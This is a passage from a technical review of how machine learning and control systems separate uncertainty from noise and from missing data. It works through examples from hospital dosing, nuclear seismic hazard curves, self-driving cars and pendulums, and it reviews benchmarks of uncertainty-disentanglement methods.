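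Noise here means that similar patients respond differently to the same treatment. Epistemic uncertainty is high when the records contain few patients in a given state or few examples of a given dose. Festor and colleagues estimate both from the distribution of future reward, using a variant of the method that Clements and colleagues tested on a task set beside a cliff.

One proposal is to show the doctor separate figures for noise and epistemic uncertainty. If noise is high and epistemic uncertainty is low, there is good evidence that such patients are unpredictable, so staff should watch this one closely. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the program's recommendation is based on little data, and the doctor should give it little weight. A single figure for total uncertainty would not distinguish these cases.

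Festor and colleagues first checked the estimates on small artificial grids. In a grid without randomness, they removed 99% of the data from the central square, and the epistemic estimate rose there. In another grid, wind had a 20% chance of blowing the agent off a cliff at each step. The noise estimate was higher further from the goal, where the agent had more windy steps ahead.

In the hospital data, epistemic uncertainty was mostly low for frequently visited states and high only for rarer ones. A sound estimate should show this pattern, but a simple count of similar patients would show much the same pattern. The study did not measure whether having both uncertainty estimates improved doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes.

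Past records also have a weakness that neither figure measures. Suppose doctors gave larger doses to patients who looked more ill, based on signs missing from the records. Those patients would die more often, and the program could wrongly learn that large doses are harmful. More records of the same kind would make it more confident in that mistake. Festor and colleagues suggest that staff could concentrate on the patients with the most uncertain predictions and leave the others to the program. That would be dangerous for patients affected by such an error, because the program would report little uncertainty about them.

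### Nuclear and earthquake risk

Nuclear engineers have the longest practice in keeping the two kinds of uncertainty apart. To decide how much shaking a power plant must withstand, they calculate a hazard curve, which gives the average number of times a year that shaking at the site will exceed each level. For a single fault that always produces the same size of earthquake, the curve is

λ(a) = ν × P( shaking > a, given an earthquake )

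where ν is the average number of earthquakes a year and a is the level of shaking. A full analysis adds up the contributions from many faults, magnitudes and distances.

Two earthquakes of the same size and at the same distance can shake a site very differently. Seismic hazard analysts treat this variation as aleatoric and average over it, so every hazard curve includes it. They treat uncertainty about which scientific model is right as epistemic, and compute a separate curve for each plausible model.

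Suppose the fault produces one earthquake every hundred years on average. One model predicts typical shaking of 0.1 g at the site, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Another, equally plausible, predicts 0.2 g. In both models, the logarithm of the shaking follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. The invented example gives these average numbers of exceedances per 10,000 years:

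| Level of shaking | First model | Second model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g | 50 | 88 | 69 |
| 0.2 g | 12 | 50 | 31 |
| 0.4 g | 1.0 | 12 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 g | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Each column shows the effect of randomness, and each row shows the effect of not knowing which model is right. If the plant must withstand any shaking that occurs more often than once in 10,000 years, the first model requires a design level of about 0.4 g, the second about 0.8 g, and the average curve about 0.7 g.

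The average does not show how unsure the engineers are about which model is right. A plant built for 0.7 g would face stronger shaking about once in 170,000 years if the first model is right, but about once in 5,400 years if the second is. Better measurements of ground motion could show which model to trust and so raise or lower the design level, but they would not make the next earthquake any more predictable. An error in the model would also affect every plant designed with it, just as a shared steering bias affects a whole fleet of cars.

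Real studies have many more than two curves. Analysts list the possible answers to each disputed question, such as how often a fault slips and how shaking fades with distance. They give each answer a weight, often based on expert judgement, and calculate a curve for every combination. They can then report the mean curve with percentiles that show how much the models' results differ.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance document NUREG-1855, first issued in 2009 and revised in 2017, covers uncertainty in risk assessments for nuclear plants more generally. These assessments represent random events, such as pump failures, directly in their probability models. The guidance is mainly about the epistemic uncertainty that remains, which it divides into three types:

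- Parameter uncertainty concerns numbers such as a pump's failure rate. Analysts give each number a probability distribution and calculate the effect on the final risk.
- Model uncertainty concerns the choice between different descriptions of the same process. Analysts repeat the calculation with reasonable alternatives to see whether the decision would change.
- Completeness uncertainty concerns risks that the assessment leaves out. Analysts may show that an omitted risk is too small to matter, or limit the decision to matters that the assessment covers.

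For example, suppose a plant owner proposes a change that would raise the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core. US regulators regard an increase of less than one in a million per year as very small. The main analysis gives a mean increase of 0.5 in a million, but a reasonable alternative model gives 3 in a million. Because the first figure is below the guideline and the second is above it, the owner has to justify the choice of model.

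The comparison with the guideline uses a mean, which combines both kinds of uncertainty in one number. Analysts must still separate them to calculate the mean correctly, as in the earlier example of two pumps with a shared failure rate.

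## Does the line between the two depend on the model and the task?

Hoel and colleagues treated a car hidden behind a building as noise, although their lorry could have checked for it by creeping up to the corner. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, from structural engineering, allows this. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (aleatoric) otherwise. The label then depends on what the modeller can do, so two engineers can label the same gust differently without either being wrong.

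### A gust with and without a wind sensor

On the ridge road from the earlier example, gusts give the car's drift a variance of 625 square centimetres. The log records position, heading and steering but not wind, so data from more passes does not change this variance.

Now suppose the engineers fit a sensor that detects each gust shortly before it hits, and its reading has a correlation of 0.8 with the drift that follows. In a linear model, the reading explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance, so the unexplained variance falls from 625 to 225. The standard deviation falls from 25 to 15 centimetres, and a margin of two standard deviations falls from 50 to 30 centimetres, though the wind is the same.

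The line also depends on when the planner decides. A planner that chooses between the ridge and the valley the evening before has no reading yet, so it still faces the full 625. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) recounts a similar argument from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, that an uncertainty can count as epistemic until the decision maker stops looking for information, and as aleatoric from then on. If a new way of finding out turns up, it "transforms" back into epistemic uncertainty. In the lorry example, uncertainty about the hidden car is epistemic while the lorry still has time to creep forward, and becomes aleatoric once the lorry has to commit.

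### Five sources of uncertainty

Sale and colleagues separate the type of an uncertainty from its source, meaning the part of the system where it arises. They describe five sources in dynamical systems:

| Source | Example in the car | Effect of a longer horizon | Usual type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Position in the lane at the start | Shrinks if the system is stable, grows if it is unstable | Epistemic, unless the start itself varies by chance |
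| Process noise | Gusts | Builds up until stabilizing forces balance it | Aleatoric |
| Partial observation | Sideways speed, which no sensor measures directly | Usually grows between readings and falls at each one | Epistemic |
| Parameters | Grip | Compounds, sometimes exponentially | Epistemic |
| Model structure | A missing effect, such as weight shifting under braking | Tends to dominate over long horizons | Epistemic, but more data may not help |

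The running example is a pendulum slowed by friction. If it starts near the bottom, friction shrinks any error in the starting angle. With the example's settings, only about 3% of the error remains after a little over two swings. But if the possible starting states include some that swing back and some that go over the top, a small initial uncertainty leads to two very different outcomes.

Random pushes keep adding uncertainty while friction removes it, so the spread eventually levels off. For the noise strength in one of the illustrations, the small-angle formula gives a final standard deviation of about 34 degrees for the pendulum. The earlier rule that independent errors grow with the square root of the number of steps therefore applies to a car that makes no corrections. A controller that keeps steering back to the centre of the lane stops the spread from growing indefinitely.

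When a pendulum's friction is unknown, its predicted paths spread apart at first but later converge, because the pendulum ends up hanging at rest whatever the amount of friction. If an unknown parameter instead determines where the system ends up, the predictions stay spread out. They may even differ on whether the system will settle down, oscillate or behave chaotically.

Under partial observation, uncertainty can be epistemic even when more data cannot reduce it. Suppose gusts add 1 square centimetre to the variance of the car's position between camera readings, and each reading has an error variance of 2 square centimetres. The variance of the position estimate eventually alternates between 2 before each reading and 1 after it. Sale and colleagues would call this uncertainty epistemic because the car has a definite position. But further readings from the same camera will not bring the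 variance of the current position below 1.

### The pendulum's release angle

Uncertainty about the pendulum's starting angle can be aleatoric or epistemic. Sale and colleagues imagine a person who releases the pendulum by hand at a slightly different angle each time. The uncertainty is aleatoric if the model describes this variation, and epistemic if it describes one release whose angle someone has measured imperfectly.

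Suppose the angle varies between releases with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Recording a thousand releases would establish that figure precisely but would not narrow the prediction for the next one. Once the person lets go, a camera with an error of 0.5 degrees would cut the prediction's standard deviation to just under 0.5 degrees. Similarly, TRIAGE treated a change in a cube's weight as epistemic, but if a conveyor delivered cubes of random weight, the next cube's weight would be aleatoric until the robot could weigh it.

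### Errors in the structure of the model

Structural error is harder to classify as lack of data or inherent noise, because it concerns models outside the set the planner uses. A common simplification of the pendulum replaces sin θ with θ in the formula for the restoring force. The simplified force is only 0.5% too large at 10 degrees, so data from gentle swings do not reveal the error, but it is 57% too large at 90 degrees. At 180 degrees the true force is zero while the simplified force is still increasing with the angle, so the model cannot represent a pendulum going over the top.

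Suppose an engineer fits the strength of this simplified force to very many gentle swings. By the earlier formula, the posterior variance of the strength falls towards zero, and so does the epistemic variance of every prediction, including the badly wrong one at 90 degrees. The posterior only divides probability among the candidate models, so more data cannot move any of it to a model outside that set.

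If the training data cover the conditions where the model fails, the error can look like noise instead. Suppose grip on the valley road depends on temperature, and the car has no thermometer. It has driven there ten thousand times at normal speed. Half the trips were on cold mornings, with a mean drift of 54 centimetres, and half on warm afternoons, with a mean of 6. Each probabilistic network learns a mean of 30 and a noise variance of 576 + 49 = 625, where the 576 comes from the difference between cold and warm trips. The networks all make the same prediction, so the epistemic estimate is close to zero. When the car had made only three passes and the grip was fixed but unknown, the same 576 was epistemic.

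A thermometer would cut the variance to 49, but neither of the two uncertainty estimates shows this. An engineer who plotted the drifts would see two clusters instead of a bell curve and might suspect a missing variable. Adding more types of model to the list also helps, but only with errors that someone has thought of.

### Two words for many quantities

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that two categories cannot express all the quantities researchers use them for. They find that researchers have applied "aleatoric" to at least four:

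- the spread in the training data
- the spread in the data used for evaluation
- the average noise that the current models predict
- the uncertainty that would remain after training on unlimited data

The quantities that could be called aleatoric uncertainty can differ widely. Suppose the car's log comes from calm days, when the drift has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, but engineers evaluate the car in gales, when the standard deviation is 25. After a few calm passes, the networks predict 15 on average, which unlimited calm-day data would bring down to 10. A margin of two standard deviations would be 20, 30 or 50 centimetres, depending on whether the engineer took the aleatoric uncertainty to be 10, 15 or 25.

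Researchers also use "epistemic" in different ways. Some use it for the reduction in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring, others for the spread of the model's parameters or for mutual information. A neural network with very uncertain parameters can still make confident predictions, because many settings of the parameters give the same output.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from the decision. An engineer specifies a loss function, a method of learning and a policy for gathering data, which together determine how much m more measurements should help:

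reducible uncertainty = h(now) − E( h(after m more measurements) )

Here h is their measure of uncertainty from earlier, the lowest expected loss under the planner's current beliefs. If the loss is squared error, h is the variance of the prediction.

The earlier steering model, y = θu + e, shows how much the policy matters. The noise e and the unknown response θ again have variances of 1, and the controller wants to predict the effect of a strong command, u = 3. The variance of that prediction is 1 + 3² × 1 = 10. The usual split calls 9 of this epistemic and 1 aleatoric. What the controller can actually achieve depends on the commands it uses to gather data:

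| Commands used to gather data | Variance after 10 measurements | Variance after unlimited measurements |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| u = 0.1 | 9.2 | 1 |
| u = 0 | 10 | 10 |

With infinite data, commands of 0.1 and 1 reduce uncertainty equally, but ten measurements at 0.1 achieve only a tenth of the reduction. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend paying less attention to the split that assumes infinite data and estimating how much a realistic amount of data would reduce uncertainty.

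### Definitions that contradict each other

Kirchhof and colleagues make a different objection, that popular definitions lead to opposite answers to the same question. They consider a yes-or-no outcome for which only two models remain plausible, one giving it a probability of 0 and the other 1. In the car example, this would mean that the car either always skids on a certain bend or never does.

Epistemic uncertainty on this bend is at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to its minimum if it means the range of models not yet ruled out, because learning has eliminated all but two. On another bend, every skid probability from 0 to 1 might be equally plausible. The mutual information, which measures disagreement, is 0.69 nats for the first bend and 0.19 for the second, so the two definitions rank the bends in opposite orders. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty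 by how much training data lies near the input, which would require further information about both bends.

Mutual information is the more useful measure for choosing where to test. One pass shows whether the car always skids on the first bend, but reveals much less about the second.

Definitions also differ on structural error. Even the best straight-line model of a curved relationship leaves some error after unlimited data. Kirchhof and colleagues report that some researchers call this error aleatoric, because no model of that type can remove it, while others call it epistemic, because a better type of model could. Both groups would probably call the 576 from the missing thermometer aleatoric, since the data lack the variable that explains it. But Sale and colleagues list a missing state variable under structural uncertainty, which they call epistemic.

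Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two words because they consider them useful for rough communication, but they ask researchers to follow the words with an exact definition and a statement of the task.

### The case for keeping the distinction

Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defend the distinction in a 2026 paper whose title calls it "meaningful and indispensable for machine learning". They argue that an ordinary probability distribution represents aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, a weather forecaster may be certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% with little confidence because data are lacking. A single probability of rain cannot express how confident the forecaster is in it, but a second-order distribution can, because it assigns a probability to each possible chance of rain.

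This argument applies only partly to control. In their work on dynamical systems, Sale and colleagues point out that the quantity of interest may have a single true value, such as the pendulum's current angle. An ordinary distribution, read as a degree of belief, is then enough to represent epistemic uncertainty. A second-order distribution is useful when the truth is itself a distribution, as with the strength of gusts.

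Second-order methods also have critics. *Position* (2025), a paper on estimating epistemic uncertainty, cites analyses of one family of these methods in which the size of the epistemic estimate depends heavily on a training setting. These estimates are then meaningful only relative to one another, which is a problem for a safety filter that compares them with a fixed threshold.

Structural engineers have a practical reason to distinguish lack of data from inherent noise. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe a structure whose strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, under a load with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. With these values, the probability of failure is 0.27%. But engineers estimate such values from limited data. If the mean strength could be anywhere from 45 to 55, the probability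 of failure lies between about 0.06% and 1.0%. With that range, the owner can judge whether more strength tests could change the decision.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bickford Smith and colleagues still divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, and Sale and colleagues accept that the classification depends on the task and the modelling assumptions. They disagree mainly about whether the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are precise enough to base methods on.

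### A working answer for control

Which uncertainty a controller can reduce depends on its sensors, its class of models, the time it has to learn and, as the steering table shows, the commands it may use to gather data. Once the engineer has fixed these, reducible uncertainty is the part that the controller can expect to remove before it has to act.

This handles most of the awkward cases. The gusts contribute 625 to the irreducible variance without a wind sensor and 225 with one, provided the reading arrives in time. The car's uncertain position has an irreducible variance of 1 with the present camera, even though the car has a definite position. The time limit matters because reducing epistemic uncertainty is sometimes a matter of time and resources, as TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification* notes. If a quantity would take a year to measure, the uncertainty about it is irreducible for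 a car that must brake within a second.

The label will not always affect the decision. In a review of earthquake hazard methods, the US National Academies observed that the epistemic part of the uncertainty depends on which models the analysts select, and questioned how far users need the separation. PNNL, a US national laboratory, set out to test whether the labels matter in a study of nuclear safety margins by changing them and checking whether the conclusions held. An engineer could run the same test on a planner. The choice clearly matters in the earlier drift example, where treating a constant steering bias as fresh noise at every step lowered the calculated risk from 62% to 2.5%.

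That example also shows that the working answer is incomplete, because the danger there depends on whether the error persists, not on whether anyone can reduce it. On the cold valley road, a car without a thermometer cannot reduce its uncertainty before it sets off, but the grip stays poor for the whole trip. A planner that treats the temperature effect as noise and redraws it at every step will underestimate the danger. It needs to account for how long each error lasts as well as whether data can reduce it.

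Fixing the class of models also makes structural error irreducible by definition, which may discourage engineers from looking for a better model. The controller cannot easily correct this itself, because it usually has to predict the benefit of new data with the model it already has. In the thermometer example, that model would correctly predict almost no benefit from another thousand passes, but the controller could not use it to calculate how much a thermometer would help.

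## How well do current methods separate the two?

A planner can respond differently to noise and to missing data only if it correctly estimates how much uncertainty comes from each. Real data alone can't show whether those estimates are right, because a log of a car's past drifts records where the car went but not how much of each drift a better model could have predicted. Researchers therefore either generate synthetic data with known uncertainty or change a real dataset in a way that should affect only one of the two estimates.

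### Tasks with known answers

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built 312 regression tasks with known true uncertainty. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets, on subjects such as wine and concrete, and generated the outputs for each task by drawing a random function from a known family and adding noise of known strength. The methods were given only the noisy points. Because the researchers knew the family and the noise strength, they could calculate the correct posterior over functions.

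The functions came from Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees or small neural networks. The noise was constant, rose steadily in one direction, peaked in two regions or jumped at a boundary. In half of the tasks, the outermost fifth of the inputs had no training data.

Wizgall and colleagues scored 17 methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if a method puts all inputs in the true order of uncertainty and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. Average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty.

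VLGP and SNGP-Het did best on both kinds of uncertainty. VLGP fits one Gaussian process to the mean and another to the noise. SNGP-Het is a neural network that ends in an approximate Gaussian process, with a constraint on its layers that helps keep distant inputs apart in the network's internal features. Without such a constraint, a network can give an unfamiliar input the same features as a training point, and its last layer then cannot distinguish them. A similar method without the constraint scored 0.38 for epistemic uncertainty, against 0.65 for SNGP-Het, although their output layers also differ.

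Adding the constraint to ensembles made no difference. Ensembles are also limited because a variance calculated from a few networks is itself noisy. Wizgall and colleagues estimate that this noise alone caps the rank correlation at about 0.7 for ten networks. PETS uses five networks, so its cap should be lower.

The researchers chose each method's settings by how well its total uncertainty fitted held-out data, not by how accurately the method divided that uncertainty between lack of data and inherent noise. An engineer working with real data would usually have to do the same.

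### The deployment gap

Disagreement between networks leaves out one part of the epistemic uncertainty. For squared error, Wizgall and colleagues define the whole as

epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible functions + (prediction − mean of the plausible functions)²

The correct posterior determines which functions are plausible given the data. The second term, the deployment gap, is the error that arises because the model in use does not predict the average of those functions.

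On the valley road, drifts of 6 and 54 centimetres were equally plausible, so the mean is 30 centimetres and the variance is 576 square centimetres. Suppose every network has learned only from gentle driving and predicts 6 centimetres. The deployment gap is (6 − 30)², another 576, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1,152. Direct calculation gives the same result, since the prediction is exactly right half the time and 48 centimetres off the other half. The disagreement between the networks is zero because they all predict 6.

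Every method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty tracked the variance of the plausible functions more closely than the total epistemic uncertainty. The estimates therefore tended to leave out errors in the methods' predictions. No one can calculate the difference between the estimate and the total for a real machine, because that would require the correct posterior, so an engineer has to look for it by comparing predictions with new measurements.

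### Telling red wine from white

Many researchers test epistemic estimates by checking whether they rise on out-of-distribution inputs. Wizgall and colleagues examined this practice by training the methods on white wines, described by 11 chemical measurements, and testing them on a mix of red wines and white wines held out of training. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen red wine gets a higher epistemic estimate than a randomly chosen white one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

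The best methods scored 0.98, but so did a simple measure of distance from the training data. The researchers then selected red and white wines equally far from that data. The selected reds differed from the whites in their combinations of measurements, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity.

| Source of the score | All wines | Wines matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| True posterior variance | 0.99 | 0.64 |
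| Distance from the training data | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| VLGP | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.97 | 0.67 |

The fall from 0.98 to 0.67 is large, but on the tasks based on Gaussian processes, the score for the true posterior variance fell just as far. Epistemic uncertainty was only slightly higher for most of the matched red wines than for the whites, so even a perfect estimate of it could not have separated them reliably.

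The change in the methods' ranking is more worrying. Among the white wines, VLGP and SNGP-Het followed the true variance much more closely than the ensemble did. But from the matched whites to the matched reds, the true variance typically rose by 36%, while the ensemble's estimate rose by 49%, VLGP's rose by only 5%, and SNGP-Het's fell by 15%. A method that ranks familiar inputs well may therefore fail to respond to an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values. For a car, this could happen at normal speed on a cold morning if all the cold-weather data came from slow driving.

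The test also offers some support for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Adding the noise estimate to the epistemic one made most of the neural networks worse at spotting red wine, and one method's score fell from 0.98 to 0.74. However, the test used a single pair of datasets, with only about 134 wines of each colour after matching.

### Changing one kind at a time

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, set two conditions for disentanglement. Consistency means that each estimate rises and falls with its own kind of uncertainty. Orthogonality means that an estimate does not respond to the other kind when the two vary independently.

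Most earlier tests checked only for consistency. An estimate of total uncertainty can pass these tests without separating the two kinds. In the car example, the total rises both when the gusts get stronger and when data on grip are missing.

De Jong and colleagues trained image classifiers and other models on 1% to 100% of their data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. In a separate experiment, they gave random labels to 0% to 100% of the training examples, which should mainly change aleatoric uncertainty. They tried four ways of approximating the posterior, including ensembles. They also compared the entropy split with a version of the variance split that works on a classifier's raw scores.

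Methods could achieve consistency, but none was fully orthogonal. In the photograph tests, the aleatoric estimate usually rose as the training set grew, even though the photographs were no more ambiguous.

Overfitting is a likely reason. A network learns how strong the noise is from the errors left after it fits the data, and with few data points it can fit the noise as well. Even a model that learns only a mean and a variance from N measurements will, on average, estimate the noise variance at (N − 1)/N of its true value. After three passes through the valley, the average estimate would be 33 square centimetres instead of 49. A flexible network could fit all three points exactly and estimate almost no noise.

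The opposite error also occurs. *HybridFlow* (Van Katwyk and Bergen, 2025) cites a finding by Seitzer and colleagues that networks trained with the usual likelihood loss count error from poor fit as noise. The aleatoric estimate can therefore be too low where the network overfits and too high where it underfits.

When de Jong and colleagues randomized labels, both the epistemic and noise estimates rose under the variance split, while the epistemic estimate stayed fairly steady under the entropy split. Some rise in the epistemic estimate would have been correct, however, because a model learns less from noisy data. The experiment with different amounts of data is therefore better evidence of leakage, since more data of the same kind should not systematically raise the noise estimate.

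The researchers combine the results in one error score, the average of four terms:

error = ¼ ( |r(A, noise) − 1| + |r(E, lack of data) − 1| + |r(A, lack of data)| + |r(E, noise)| )

A and E are the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Each r is the correlation between an estimate and the model's loss of accuracy when the researchers vary the noise or the amount of data. The first two terms measure consistency and the last two measure orthogonality.

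A method that reported total uncertainty for both estimates could satisfy consistency perfectly and fail orthogonality completely, for a score of 0.5, where lower is better. Averaged over four datasets, all four methods did worse than this with the variance split, scoring between 0.51 and 0.73. With the entropy split, they scored between 0.36 and 0.46. PETS also uses a variance split, but it predicts continuous quantities such as position, so these results may not carry over to it.

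An ensemble trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, came closest to separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but the separation worked in only one direction. With the entropy split, its epistemic estimate had a correlation of only 0.015 with the effect of label noise, but its aleatoric estimate still had an absolute correlation of 0.947 with the effect of having less data.

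Pretraining made the separation worse. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-pretrained network on a smaller set of photographs. The copies disagreed very little, and both orthogonality terms were above 0.9. The error score was 0.55, compared with 0.33 for networks trained from scratch. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, independently found that the two kinds of uncertainty became more entangled in pretrained networks. This matters for robots because many use pretrained networks to interpret camera images.

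These experiments measure averages over whole datasets, so a method could pass them and still attribute the uncertainty of individual inputs to the wrong cause, which matters because a controller has to act on individual inputs.

### Correlation proves neither failure nor success

Much of the pessimism about separating lack of data from inherent noise comes from Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh's *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They compared 19 methods and found correlations between the two estimates of at least 0.88 on one set of photographs and at least 0.78 on ImageNet, which they took as a sign that the methods had failed to separate the two.

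De Jong and colleagues object that accurate estimates of the two uncertainties must be correlated if the uncertainties themselves are. A car may have little data on fast driving, and fast driving may also be noisier. Perfect estimates of both uncertainties would then rise together with speed.

Wizgall and colleagues measured how strongly the two kinds of uncertainty should correlate. In their tasks, the true noise and the true posterior variance had an average correlation of 0.42, partly because noisy measurements leave the function less certain. An ensemble's estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below the true value. If epistemic uncertainty includes the deployment gap, the true correlation for the same ensemble falls to 0.26, so its estimates were too strongly correlated.

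The high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found don't show whether the methods they tested can separate lack of data from inherent noise, because nobody knows the true correlation for their photographs. De Jong and colleagues did find real leakage by other means.

A low correlation doesn't prove success either. A method could replace its epistemic estimate with a random number and appear perfectly disentangled, because a random number is uncorrelated with everything. The correlation of 0.048 reported with TRIAGE, the robot-arm controller described earlier, has a similar weakness. In *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025) treat it as confirmation that their two signals are independent, but they had chosen the weights in their epistemic score partly to reduce this correlation.

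Their aleatoric signal also measures how far an input lies from the average of earlier data. In the wine test, a similar distance detected unfamiliar wines almost perfectly, which makes it a questionable measure of noise. Kumar and colleagues still found the two signals useful for deciding when a video system should switch to a larger network, which cut its computation by about 60% with a negligible loss of accuracy.

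### Problems with the entropy split

The entropy split did better than the variance split in de Jong and colleagues' tests. But in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) question the entropy split's two measures and the assumption that they should add up to the total uncertainty.

The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a car will skid on a bend, cannot exceed 0.69 nats. If every network predicts a 50% chance of skidding, the average entropy is already 0.69, so the epistemic part is zero. That is correct if the networks have learned that half of all cars skid there. But they might also predict 50% because they have learned nothing about the bend, and the split would still attribute all the uncertainty to noise.

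The epistemic measure, mutual information, also depends on the average prediction. If two networks put the chance of a skid at 40% and 60%, it is 0.020 nats. If they put it at 0% and 20%, it is 0.075 nats, although the gap is still 20 percentage points. Wimmer and colleagues propose a rule that shifting both predictions equally should not change the measure. Toure and Stephens prefer to break this rule, because disagreement about a rare outcome can matter a great deal when that outcome is dangerous.

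One method divides the mutual information approximately among the possible outcomes, so that a user can see which one the model is unsure about. It was tested on photographs of eyes from people with diabetes, where missing a serious case is much worse than a false alarm. Referring cases to a doctor according to the uncertainty about the serious grades reduced the study's measure of risk by 34.7% compared with using the mutual information as a whole. A controller could use the same idea to distinguish uncertainty about a collision from uncertainty about a delay.

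For continuous quantities such as position, entropy has no upper limit, so noise cannot use up the whole total. The epistemic part still depends on the noise. If both the noise and the disagreement follow bell curves,

mutual information = ½ ln( 1 + epistemic variance / aleatoric variance )

With an epistemic variance of 0.02 and a noise variance of 0.04, as in the five-network example, this gives 0.20 nats. With ten times the noise variance it gives 0.024, although the networks disagree just as much. The lower figure is appropriate for choosing what to measure, because one noisy measurement improves the model little, but it would be misleading as the basis for a safety margin.

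### Why evidential networks fail

An evidential network is a single network that outputs a whole distribution over possible predictions, which avoids the cost of training an ensemble. In the usual version for continuous quantities, one output, ν, acts like a count of supporting observations:

epistemic variance = aleatoric variance / ν

The training data contain only outcomes, and their likelihood depends only on the network's combined prediction. Suppose the total variance is 625 square centimetres. With ν = 0.085, the network attributes 49 to noise and 576 to lack of data, as on the valley road. With ν = 10,000, it attributes almost all 625 to noise, as on the ridge. The network can adjust its other outputs to make the combined prediction identical in both cases, so the likelihood is the same for both splits. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) established this problem in *Is Epistemic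 Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* and concluded that the epistemic estimates are meaningful only relative to one another.

An extra penalty in the training loss pushes ν down wherever errors are large, including where the data are merely noisy, so noise raises the epistemic estimate. In Wizgall and colleagues' tests, a method based on decision trees had the same type of output, and its two uncertainty estimates had a correlation of 1.00. The evidential neural network was one of the two worst methods at ranking epistemic uncertainty.

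Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, also show that the epistemic estimate does not vanish even with infinite data. They argue that evidential networks work as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, and succeed in practice despite estimating uncertainty poorly. In the wine test, though, the evidential network did no better than guessing even as a detector, scoring 0.48 on the full set of wines. That was only one regression task, and other versions of the network may do better.

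### Training the two estimates separately

Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* that deriving both estimates from the same prediction ties them together. They try to separate the two by giving each estimate its own part of the network and its own training target. The aleatoric part learns from disagreement between the people who labelled the data, the epistemic part learns from the model's prediction errors, and training one part does not affect the other.

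On five text datasets, one method's estimates of uncertainty from lack of data (epistemic) and from inherent noise (aleatoric) had correlations between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. Part of this reduction came from a penalty on the correlation. Without the penalty, the correlation was between 0.12 and 0.23 in 24 runs on one dataset, and the aleatoric estimate failed to track ambiguity on another, which labels text with many different emotions.

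The aleatoric estimate improved much more than the epistemic one. Its correlation with the true ambiguity of the text was 0.42 to 0.74, compared with 0.21 to 0.41 for an ordinary ensemble. The epistemic estimate's correlation with errors was 0.33 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 to 0.31 for the ensemble.

The epistemic estimate is trained on prediction errors, which is a weakness because those errors include noise. Even a perfect model makes errors on ambiguous text. The noisy TV problem has the same cause. On one dataset, Mukherjee and colleagues sorted questions into four groups by whether the epistemic and aleatoric estimates were high or low. The model answered 76% correctly when both were low but 83% when only the aleatoric estimate was high, so a user who trusted the first group most would have relied on less accurate answers.

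A controller would also need something to replace the human labellers. An engineer could start a machine from the same state many times, give it the same command, and record how much the results vary. This is easy in a simulator but harder on a real road, where the wind and the surface change between attempts and some of the most important states are too dangerous to repeat.

### From rankings to safety margins

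Most of these tests score rankings or correlations on isolated predictions. A ranking is enough to decide which road to survey first, but to enforce a chance constraint, a planner needs the size of the uncertainty over its whole planning horizon.

A method that reports a quarter of the true variance everywhere would rank the variances perfectly but halve every standard deviation. On the ridge, where the mean drift is 30 centimetres and the true standard deviation is 25, a margin of two standard deviations would shrink from 50 to 25 centimetres. The planner would accept a lane with 55 centimetres of room, and the chance of leaving it would be 16% instead of 2.3%.

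Thresholds have the same problem. UPSi, the safety filter described earlier, can require noise to make up at least 90% of the total variance. If its estimate of the epistemic variance is a quarter of the true value, the filter will accept states where noise actually makes up only 69%.

Calibration tests check the size of the predicted uncertainty by counting how often outcomes fall within the predicted range. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, the Singh paper described earlier, tested the robot model RWM-U and found that its ranges were far too narrow at 100 steps. Better propagation corrected only part of the error.

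*HopCast* (2025) compares a different type of model with probabilistic ensembles that carry uncertainty forward in one of three ways, including the particles used in PETS. It reports that its model's multi-step predictions were more accurate and better calibrated than the ensembles' predictions with any of the three methods. It also explains that poor calibration can make a PETS planner too optimistic or too cautious.

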